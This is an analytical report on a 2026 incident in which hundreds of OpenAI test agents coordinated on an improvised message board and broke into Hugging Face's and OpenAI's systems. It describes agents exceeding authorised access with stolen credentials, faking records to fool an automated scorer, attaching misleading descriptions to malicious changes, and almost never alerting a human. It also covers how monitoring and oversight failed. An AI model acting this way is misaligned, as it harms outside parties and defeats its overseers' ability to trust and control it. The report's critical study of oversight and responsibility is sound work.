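The attack grew out of the search for information about the scorer. On 9 July, the agent that founded the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that contained another model's attempts at similar tasks, and asked whether anyone had login details. The next morning, an agent found working login details that people had left exposed online and posted them.

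Early on 11 July, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to release private data. Another agent reproduced the result and shared it, and hundreds of agents dropped their other work. By about 16:00, one agent was running its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and others spread further from there. OpenAI found that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the programs that process its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

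Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all those that Wijk and colleagues had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk's team does not know why they stopped. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Participation in the attack began to climb quickly at about 06:00 on 11 July, when some 20% of the agents on the board were taking part. By about 16:00, over 90% were. Someone counting participants would therefore have had roughly ten hours to see the attack growing, but the useful warning was probably shorter, because more agents joined between 08:00 and 09:00 than in any other hour. Someone who knew about the board itself would have had more than two days' warning.

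The rise resembles one of Granovetter's cascades. If it was one, the agents must have had different thresholds for joining, even though nearly all of them ran on the same model, because agents with identical thresholds and the same information would have joined at almost the same time.

But a gradual rise is weak evidence that agents waited for a threshold number of others to join. They could read messages about the attack, but they had no count of how many others had joined. News also took time to spread across a crowded board. And each success opened up more of Hugging Face's systems, so even an agent that ignored how many others had joined would have had more reason to join later.

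### Reasons for joining and for refusing

The agents' writing suggests that they joined more because it was useful than because many others had joined. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, 25 had been assigned the work by another agent, and 21 wanted to help the others. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully.

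OpenAI says more simply that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions. The two accounts overlap, since a record of someone else's attempt might reveal both a solution and how it was scored. But many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution, which favours the view that they were mostly looking for information about the scorer.

The agents often recognised that they were doing something they weren't supposed to. Wijk and colleagues sampled transcripts on this point and found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

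These are familiar human excuses, and poor ones. The agent had no honest way to pass the test, but failing it would have harmed no one outside OpenAI. The participation of other agents did not give any of them the right to use Hugging Face's computers.

The agents found another excuse in their own rules. They had invented holds to keep out of each other's way. One agent that had obtained access to a cloud service checked whether the board had placed a hold on using it, found none, and decided it was free to look around. It accepted the lack of a hold in place of permission from the system's owners.

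A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines and decided not to on ethical grounds, but it kept exploring with stolen credentials.

An agent that had gained the means to send email considered asking a researcher for access to a dataset, and it asked the board for consent or a veto. In the clearest refusal, another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system, and the first agent obeyed. Judging by its name, the agent that vetoed the email had itself been willing to break into a company's servers, since it had found the Hugging Face credentials and first extracted data with them.

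Hardly any agent thought of telling a human what was going on. Wijk and colleagues used a model to search all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered raising the alarm or tried to. The search produced ten results, of which only three to six were real. That is less than half a per cent of the transcripts, and none of these agents alerted anyone. The search could have missed some cases, though probably not enough to change the conclusion.

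The agents that considered reporting gave reasons for not doing it. Some reasoned that it wasn't their task, and others that they had no one to report to, though they did not look for a way to report. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were a proper authority.

### Proposed causes

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. The evidence comes mostly from OpenAI's own review of training and testing.

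Training had sometimes rewarded shortcuts. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach it, copied it and received the reward. Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a website that had no setting for the time. It took control of the machine and changed the time. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs for the research model.

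Persistence also seems to have played a part. Agents were more likely to take part in the message board the more reasoning OpenAI allowed them to do. This may be partly because an agent that runs for days has more chances to come across a board than one that stops after an hour.

OpenAI had also trained the research model to collaborate through an official tool, while agents were already leaving unofficial notes. In rare cases, agents in training used improvised channels like these notes, and training reinforced the habit. In the run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data that other agents should not have had, rose sharply. By July, the model may therefore have been more inclined to look for help in a shared store.

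The agents may also have cheated because they had no acceptable way to give up, though neither report names this cause. OpenAI observes that its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task. If an agent that correctly reported its task as impossible scored no better than one that had failed, it had little reason to stop. A simple test would be to give credit for such reports and measure how much less the agents cheat.

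These explanations are all plausible, but neither report describes an experiment that removes one cause while keeping the rest. Wijk and colleagues did not study how the behaviour arose in training. The agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol are another reason for caution, because they show that a released model could be drawn into the attack when its filters were off. However, they made up only about 5% of the attackers and may just have joined a board that others had built.

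The willingness to break rules came before contact between agents. On 8 May, before the first note, an agent working alone tried to get onto the internet through the package store. Many agents here did things that would have been unacceptable from one agent alone, unlike in the pricing and driving experiments, where harm came from agents whose individual conduct looked acceptable. Communication let the agents build on each other's discoveries, cite each other's conduct, and seek the board's approval.

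### Aims and safeguards

The agents' reasoning gives little evidence that they were a hostile group, although a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents can easily look like the work of one. They were trying to pass a test, and the coordinator seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face when it found no connection to the software it was supposed to attack.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified records in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases they found were small trials, and the agents said they meant to deceive the automated scorer. The agents tried to deceive people much less often. The clearest examples were misleading descriptions that agents attached to harmful changes in Hugging Face's files.

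This evidence covers what the agents wrote while pursuing one goal for a few days, so it can't rule out aims they did not write down. Wijk and colleagues also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The lack of hostility made little practical difference to Hugging Face.

Besides the filters, the agents lacked other safeguards that OpenAI's customers normally have. They weren't given the usual standing instructions to stay within bounds, and no second model reviewed their risky actions. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's instructions and software, the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the attack. These results are preliminary, and they come from OpenAI's evaluation of its own safeguards.

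A hundredfold reduction would be a large improvement, but its effect on a group is hard to predict. It would cut 700 attackers to seven, and seven agents might never have got far into Hugging Face because the attack depended on so many shared discoveries. But it took only one agent to open the main board and one to find the credentials.

### Other boards

The July board outlasted most of the agents that had used it. After 13 July, another set of agents rediscovered it and began signing messages, as the earlier agents had. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI discovered the activity that day and began shutting the tests down.

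Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that, since at least May, the models involved had tended to create various unauthorised boards. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of improvised boards among other companies' agents. This makes it less likely that the behaviour was peculiar to one model or test, though they give no figures for how common it is.

The events of 19 July also show that agents can affect one another without being in contact. The store already held what the later agents needed, so they did not have to exchange messages with the earlier ones.

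## What do such interactions do to the people who build the agents?

OpenAI discovered its agents' attack on Hugging Face because the agents had attacked OpenAI too. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in the company's research systems set off an investigation. A day later, staff connected the activity with a break-in that Hugging Face had made public on 16 July. After that disclosure, but before staff made the connection, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was safe.

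### Damage to OpenAI's own systems

The agents crashed the package store, and from 9 July an agent also planted a substitute there for a trusted piece of software, so that any program requesting the original would get the agent's version. The agent did this to try to get its version loaded by the system it had to break into, which would have let it complete its task. OpenAI found no evidence that any program ever ran the substitute.

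The worst damage came on 19 July. Some agents used a recently published flaw in Linux to take control of a machine underneath their test environment, then moved into connected systems. The agents that regained administrator access to the store that day then took over a cluster of machines in OpenAI's cloud and set up connections that may have exposed part of the company's internal systems to the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool.

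Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and started a full rebuild of the cluster. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products, so the damage was to its research.

This is largely the company's own account of its losses, although it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings. The outside investigators from METR and Redwood can't confirm the events of 19 July because OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

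### Pauses and new safeguards

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. It also stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, and then checked each piece of work before letting it resume.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models the company meant to release. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, with rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

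OpenAI attributes this delay partly to the incident and partly to early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety framework. It might therefore have imposed some of the new restrictions even without the incident. OpenAI's later pause and its decision to shelve a release had other triggers, so they aren't effects of this attack.

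OpenAI says the August measures cost a great deal but doesn't give an amount. The most specific figure is for the software that now checks the reasoning and actions of the company's more capable models whenever they train or take tests with tools. This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models does, so a test that takes 1,000 hours of computer time needs about 200 more. Unlike the pause, this extra computing continues for as long as the monitoring does.

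Before the attack, OpenAI had avoided part of this burden by monitoring most of its internal coding agents but not the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may overstate how early the system would detect the next incident, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it made its monitors better at recognising exactly this kind of behaviour.

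### Official inquiries

By early August, the attorneys general of 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company later that month. Delaware's Department of Justice had also subpoenaed it by early November (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

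The Republican senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called it reckless to have continued testing after detecting the behaviour. On 30 September, Hawley chaired a hearing on "rogue AI", which ended without agreement on next steps, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). He and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced a bill on liability for hacking by agents. But AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that in mid-October Congress had still not passed a federal AI law and was out of session until after the November elections.

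The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The commission wants documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing, and reportedly plans to question top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

The most concrete result so far is a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from these practices. *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) reports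 that he also alleges at least 80 other cyber incidents involving OpenAI's agents. No court has tested these claims yet.

Bonta also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted Hugging Face and the 80 other incidents as one violation each, the total would be $202,500, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The orders and the loss of profits would then matter much more than the penalties. A different way of counting could produce a far larger sum.

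OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This may be a fair complaint about which company the state chose to sue, but it is a weaker defence against the charge itself, because OpenAI was in a position to foresee a problem that every lab has identified.

### The moral crumple zone

People who work with automated systems can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". After an accident, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little control over the system. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

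One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out, and the operators thought this meant the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the system had sent power to hold the valve open. Misled by this and other instruments, the operators cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the reactor core melted. The designers of the control room had contributed to the mistake by giving the operators a signal that was easy to misread, though the accident could easily be described as operator error.

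OpenAI's on-call staff might seem to be in a similar position. On 27 June, a monitoring tool warned of suspicious activity. This was 11 days before agents opened the message board they later used for the attack. Responders traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using the package store as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The responders advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

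But the responders knew much more than the operators at Three Mile Island did. They had correctly identified what the agents were doing and could have advised stopping the test, so it is reasonable to ask them why they didn't.

It is less reasonable to treat their advice as the cause of the attack. The agent that started the July board had no information about the earlier one, so stopping the June test would have prevented the attack only if it had made OpenAI change how it ran the next test. That decision belonged to people higher up. OpenAI reports that the leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of the message board, although another team had seen an agent using it in late May. According to the company's own analysis, it lacked a clear rule about when to escalate a warning and who could stop a run.

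The engineers who ran the tests had more control over the conditions beforehand but knew little about the attack while it was happening. Forlini points out that OpenAI's monitoring did not alert them. They ran the tests without the usual safeguards because the company wanted to measure everything its models could do, so blaming them alone would overlook the people who approved that practice.

So far, public officials have criticized OpenAI's leadership. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley called the leadership's decisions reckless. Bonta blames an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Engadget, 2026). On this evidence, neither the on-call staff nor the engineers are now in the moral crumple zone.

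The new safeguards could put them in that position. When the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This partly protects them, because pausing is now the default and nobody should have to justify it. But a decision to let the agents continue will be attributed to a named person. In the first three hours of the July board, agents posted a message about every nine seconds. A responder dealing with a group that active would face about 200 new messages in the 30 minutes she had to decide.

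Whether it would be fair to blame her for a mistake depends on what the alert showed her, how many false alarms she had already dealt with that week, and how her managers had reacted the last time she paused an expensive run. OpenAI is working on tools that would end a test automatically if nobody answered a page. These would help if the responder were asleep, but not if she made the wrong decision.

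Companies can also shift blame to one another by contract. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright, describes a major AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A customer may be able to limit what an agent can access, but it can't retrain the model. If a mistake came from the training, the contract may make the customer pay for harm that the provider was better able to prevent.

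### Burdens on staff

OpenAI moved staff from other work to security, safety and alignment (work to make AI systems behave as people intend). Responders must now be available at any hour. Neither of the company's August posts describes how the people involved felt about the attack or the work that followed.

Some employees in the industry have made their views public through resignations and a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Engadget also mentions that employees and executives have called for the government to intervene in the development of the most advanced models. These views are about what governments and companies should do, and they come from people who chose to speak. We can't infer from them how many others are worried, or how many feel personally responsible for what their agents did.

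### When creators gain

Interaction between agents can also benefit their creators. In the pricing experiments, agents that kept prices high earned more for their sellers at the customers' expense. Other gains harm nobody. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* suggests that hospitals could use groups of agents to retrieve patient records and coordinate admissions. OpenAI trained its research model to persist and collaborate because these traits help agents with complex work. Even the agents' break-ins were useful in revealing unknown flaws in the package store's software, which OpenAI reported to the software's developer, JFrog.

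A creator who profits from her agent's behavior can owe something as a result, even if she did nothing wrong. Suppose a glove seller's pricing agent learns to collude with a rival's. A case of gloves that would have cost $90 now costs $96, and a clinic that buys 1,000 cases from her pays $6,000 too much. The seller took reasonable care and didn't know about the collusion, so she doesn't deserve blame. But she has $6,000 that the clinic would have kept in a competitive market. Once she finds out, there is a good argument that she should return it, because this would only put her back where she would have been without the collusion.

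But other people may also gain from the collusion. A third seller who kept her price at $90 would attract some of the clinics that were unwilling to pay $96, yet it would be strange to ask her for a refund. So gain alone doesn't create the duty. It seems to matter that the first seller's money came from the overcharge, and that her own agent helped cause it.

Profit also affects what a creator ought to notice. Unusually high profits are a warning sign, and a seller who earns them for a year without asking why has a weaker claim to innocence. The profits would help her pay for an investigation.

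A creator may bear considerable responsibility for its agents' actions even if it gains nothing from them. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, and OpenAI lost a great deal because of it. But the company ran the tests because it expected to learn something valuable about its models. If it exposed others to a risk for that benefit, it is still responsible even though the tests also went badly for OpenAI.

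### Creators and outsiders as victims

Agents took control of machines and read secrets at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, but the two companies were victims in different senses. OpenAI chose to run the tests and switch off safeguards for them, stood to benefit from the results, and could have stopped at any time. Hugging Face had no say in the tests and nothing to gain from them, and it spent days investigating an attack without knowing who was behind it.

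The agents also affected outsiders who had no dealings with the test, some of whom may never have heard of ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that an agent downloaded a 731 MB private file from one user's account. Agents also ran commands inside an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used someone's account on a third service to store stolen credentials and attack tools.

Some of the outsiders had been careless, which made the agents' work easier. Users had left login details where anyone could find them, and the application on Modal did not require a login. But someone who leaves her bicycle unlocked hasn't agreed to its theft, and her carelessness doesn't give anyone a right to take it. It might affect how much compensation she could fairly claim, but it doesn't affect whether anyone wronged her.

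The same question of consent arises inside OpenAI, because only some of its people decided to take the risk. An engineer whose project stopped in August may have had as little influence over the tests as Hugging Face did. But unlike Hugging Face, she chose to work for the company and shares in its success through her pay. If her managers ignored warnings, she has a reasonable complaint against them, but it differs from that of a stranger whose private file an agent copied.

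The pauses and new monitoring reduce the risk of another attack, which benefits everyone, including Hugging Face. But however much they cost OpenAI, they don't pay for Hugging Face's investigation or make the copied files private again. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan proposed a bill in October that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

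## Why is a group of agents harder to oversee than a single agent?

Oversight means that people can see what agents are doing, understand it and stop it in time. Reid and colleagues point out that even with a single agent, a reviewer has to keep pace with its decisions and understand them. A group gives the reviewer more to read, and the important information may be spread across many records or organisations.

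### Scale

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of agents. A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten agents form 45 pairs, while the roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board formed about 719,000. Some harms require three agents, and 1,200 agents form more than 287 million possible groups of three.

The agents sent only about one message or file for every ten pairs of agents, and they put nearly all of them on a single board. One reader could follow many exchanges there at once, so nobody has to inspect every pair. The number of pairs matters more before the agents start work, because testers can't try every combination to find out which might go wrong.

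Once the agents have finished, the bigger problem is the amount of text to read. Wijk and colleagues had six days to investigate about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A token is a word or part of a word, on average about three-quarters of a word. If each transcript had only two million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one and 130,000 hours, or about 65 working years, to read them all.

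### Divided evidence

Suppose each of a hospital's 40 wards has a purchasing agent that may spend up to $10,000 without approval. After news of a glove shortage, every agent orders $9,000 worth of gloves. Someone who checks any one order will find a permitted purchase made for a sensible reason. They would have to add up all the orders, which total $360,000, to see that the hospital has overspent and probably made the shortage worse.

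Reid and colleagues list this as a risk even when one organisation runs all the agents, because the information and reasoning behind a result may be split among them. The hospital can fix the problem easily, since someone in the finance department can add up the orders. The problem is harder to fix when nobody knows in advance which records belong together.

The July transcripts looked more suspicious than the hospital's records, because many of them showed an agent trying to cheat. A reader would have known that something was wrong, but would have needed most of the transcripts to work out what the group was doing. On their first two visits to OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues had only about 285 transcripts, and they remained very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. When they picked 100 messages from the board at random, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could find the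 author of only three.

OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set, and the investigators could identify the likely sender of 99 messages in a new sample of 100. This let them see which agents had read and answered which messages, and so reconstruct the large joint projects. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of those projects, was usually the name of the group's main coordinator.

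### Divided ownership

The agents' activity in July left records at two companies, and for several days neither knew what the other had. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* cites Hugging Face's finding that the attackers carried out about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or roughly one every 12 seconds. Hugging Face could study the effects on its systems, but it had no record of the agents' reasoning, and it contacted the FBI before anyone had told it whose agents they were.

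OpenAI had the agents' reasoning and messages but didn't know to look for an attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials because of the break-in, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

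The companies made the connection quickly once they compared their evidence. Both wanted to know what had happened, and only two of them had to talk. Getting dozens of competing firms to compare their agents' records would be much harder, because those records may contain prices, customers' details and negotiating positions.

Reid and colleagues add that a company may not notice it has this problem. It might build, test and oversee a customer service agent on the assumption that the agent will talk to people. If customers then start sending their own agents, the company's agent becomes part of a group that the company doesn't control. The company's logs contain only its own agent's side of what happens.

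### Divided attention

A hospital might have 100 delivery robots, each of which gets stuck about once every ten hours and takes a member of staff three minutes to free remotely. That makes ten calls and 30 minutes of work an hour, which one person can easily handle. But if a fire alarm closes the corridor doors and all 100 robots call at once, they create five hours of work, and the last robot in the queue may be carrying a blood sample or blocking an exit.

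The hospital planned for the average number of calls, which is adequate only if the robots get stuck at different times. Robots that run the same software and meet the same obstacle will often need help at the same time, even though none of them has become less reliable. With five people on duty, the last robot would wait about an hour, but the staff would have very little to do on an ordinary day.

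Monitoring software can reduce the work, but false alarms also increase with the number of agents. Suppose a company runs 50,000 agents, ten of which do something dangerous. Its monitor catches all ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Staff then receive about 510 alerts, only ten of them real. If the ten dangerous agents are working together, their alerts may be easier to pick out because they arrive close together or mention the same server, but staff would have to compare alerts to notice this, rather than review each one separately.

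Agents can also do a lot while people work out what an alert means. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, the decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. By 14:43, agents were reading the company's stored secrets. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

### Missed warnings

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. Its staff had come across the agents' messages in late May and again on 27 June, while investigating a port sweep, in which a program tries many possible entry points on a network.

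After the agents crashed the store on 4 July, another alert led responders to an account, storage areas and add-on programs that nobody had authorised. They realised that someone had gained administrator control. They took the store offline, cancelled the agents' login, blocked the flaw the agents had exploited and restricted what agents could ask the replacement store to do.

This was a sensible response to a break-in, but agents had built their first message board without breaking in, and they soon built another in the new store. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the first board and had not understood why contact between agents mattered. If they had understood this, they might have expected the agents to find another place to write.

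The warnings resembled problems that security staff deal with regularly, such as a network scan or a crashed server. The staff would have interpreted them differently if they had known the agents were cooperating, but only other people at OpenAI had seen evidence of this.

Even the alert of 19 July, which came after the attack, contained nothing that pointed to Hugging Face.

The number of agents explains only part of this. A single agent can also scan a network, and a company with unclear escalation rules might miss that too. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. But a reviewer used to single agents would be most likely to overlook the contact between agents.

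### AI systems as overseers

Since people could not read all the transcripts in the time available, Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, helping other agents or trying to alert a human, and selected passages for the investigators to read. The investigation used roughly $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript.

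The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which the investigators could not fully check either. Some mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues believe a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also say they could not have done the work in six days without AI.

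Using GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts added another difficulty, because some of the attackers had run on the same model. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had described the change as routine diagnostics. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the attacker had obtained approval from the other agents on the board.

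Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they could not rule it out and aren't confident they would have noticed. They also suspect that its summaries may have made the agents seem better coordinated than they were, so the errors may not all have favoured the agents.

Critics objected that this method would fail when it was needed most, because if models were working together against people, a model that had taken part would be a very poor investigator. This objection is serious, but it affects some findings more than others. People can check the number of messages, or who sent one, against the original files. The investigators also compared 20 of their reconstructed times for the agents' actions with exact times from OpenAI, and most were accurate to within a few minutes. Their account of why agents joined the attack relies much more on the model's judgement, so it deserves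 less confidence than their account of when they joined.

A model from another developer could repeat part of the analysis as a useful check. It could make its own mistakes, but it would have less in common with the agents under investigation.

### The terms of the investigation

Before the investigation, METR had said that after a serious incident, outsiders should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, The Decoder reports. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months.

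Wijk and colleagues got some of this. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth and eventually received nearly all the relevant transcripts. But OpenAI had cut off access to the main model, so they could not test how it would have behaved in other conditions. The agreed scope also excluded the model's training, the company's safeguards and its handling of the incident. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI alone. The company had little reason to invent failures, but outsiders haven't checked whether it left any out.

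OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version contained more than 100. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report points out. They took no payment besides the computing credits. They stand by their findings, but acknowledge that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

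Some critics thought these terms meant the investigation was not independent at all. OpenAI controlled the evidence and the redactions, and it could refuse to let the same people in next time. Critics also thought the team was too small and the period too narrow, since agents had compromised OpenAI's systems both before and after that period. Some want the law to require outside investigations, as it does after plane crashes.

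In OpenAI's defence, it invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in their evidence, and let them process ten times as much text per minute as on their first visit. The published findings are also unflattering to the company. The restrictions probably limited the questions the investigators could pursue more than they distorted the answers. The investigation is good evidence of how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July, but it provides very little evidence of how well OpenAI oversees its agents.

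### Advantages over watching people

In some respects, agents are easier to watch than people. An employer can't read its employees' thoughts or search a copy of everything they have said to each other, but OpenAI could do something close to both with its agents. Wijk and colleagues traced 93 of the 100 messages in the final sample to the exact action that had sent them, evidence that a detective investigating a human conspiracy would rarely have.

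OpenAI also found that the agents wrote very explicitly about their attempts to fool the automated scorer. The company went back through millions of training and testing runs to look for similar behaviour, a search that would be impossible with the private reasoning of human staff.

OpenAI argues that the safeguards it uses for customers would have detected the incident. These safeguards include the instructions and reviewing model that did well in its later tests, as well as filters that would have flagged the agents' dangerous hacking. Leaving the filters on would have defeated the purpose of the test. But software can read an agent's reasoning and alert staff without interfering with the agent's work, so OpenAI could have watched the test much more closely and still obtained its measurements.

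We don't know how long agents will remain this easy to read. The first message on the main board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". It meant that the flaw the agent had to exploit produced output that no other part of the program used, and that the agent wanted suggestions. A human reader needs that explanation, but Wijk and colleagues noticed that other agents often understood such messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks. Reid and colleagues warn that communication between agents can become even harder for people to follow, and that some methods of oversight depend on features of today's models that may not last.

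In a group of people, someone may also report wrongdoing, a safeguard that these agents almost entirely lacked. If 1,200 employees had known about a plan to break into another company, one of them would probably have told someone, but hardly any of the agents even considered doing so.

Some groups of agents are much easier to oversee than this one. Reid and colleagues describe business systems in which one agent sorts a customer's request and passes it to a specialist agent, along with all the original information. Often only one agent is active at a time, so a reviewer can follow the case from start to finish much as she would with a single agent. But agents with so little freedom are less able to handle problems their designers did not anticipate.

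## Is anyone responsible when no single agent or person caused the harm?

Poor oversight makes it hard to find out who is to blame for what a group of agents did. A more troubling possibility is that nobody is to blame, even when the record is complete. Philosophers have argued about this since 2004, when Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn. He was concerned with single machines, and some of the replies to him work less well when many agents cause the harm together.

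### The argument for a gap

Matthias had in mind machines that go on learning from experience after they leave the factory. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can foresee how it will behave.
2. A machine that learns in use acts on rules it has picked up from its own experience, which its makers did not write.
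3. So neither the maker nor the operator can control or foresee some of what it does.
4. So neither of them is responsible for those actions.
5. The machine isn't responsible either, because it is not a moral agent.
6. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

Matthias thought modern societies could not do without these machines, so he did not conclude that people should stop using them. He wanted morality and the law to adapt, since it would be unjust to blame people for what they could not control. In 2007, Robert Sparrow drew a harsher conclusion about autonomous weapons. He argued that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for war crimes, so armies should not use weapons whose actions nobody can be held responsible for.

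The step from 2 to 3 is weaker than it looks. A zookeeper who leaves a tiger's cage open can't predict whom the tiger will attack, but she knows enough to deserve blame if it attacks someone. A developer may likewise be unable to predict any particular action of an agent and still know that it tends to cheat on tests.

Interaction strengthens the argument, because the argument then applies even to agents that don't learn. Suppose the 100 purchasing agents each cancel their orders once a certain number of others have cancelled, and the supplier closes as a result and its workers lose their jobs. Each owner chose the fixed rule her agent followed and could have said exactly what it would do in any situation. But none of them knew the other 99 thresholds, so none could foresee that one cancellation would ruin the supplier, or that a slightly higher threshold could have stopped the chain of cancellations.

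Premise 3 is therefore true of the group but false of each agent. The owners had some warning, since bank runs are a familiar example of how customers who watch one another can bring down a sound business. But this knowledge doesn't help a single buyer much, because if she stays loyal while the others leave, she may just be the last to lose her supplies.

### Many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a problem in government that looks similar. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say which of them is responsible. He called this the problem of many hands, and in 1996 Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computer systems.

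Lauwaert and Oimann give the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not fitted lights to warn the captain. Several people were to blame, and the difficulty was working out what each was to blame for, and how much. More information would help with that, but not with a responsibility gap, where nobody is responsible.

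The attack on Hugging Face is mostly a problem of many hands, because many of OpenAI's staff and leaders could be to blame. A complete record of the ruined supplier's case would show 100 reasonable settings.

Some cases fall in between. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) describes corporate wrongs that result from many small failings, each too slight to deserve blame. Suppose each of the 100 owners spent a few minutes less than she should have on choosing a threshold. Each might deserve a mild reproach, but that seems an odd response to a bankruptcy, even when repeated 100 times.

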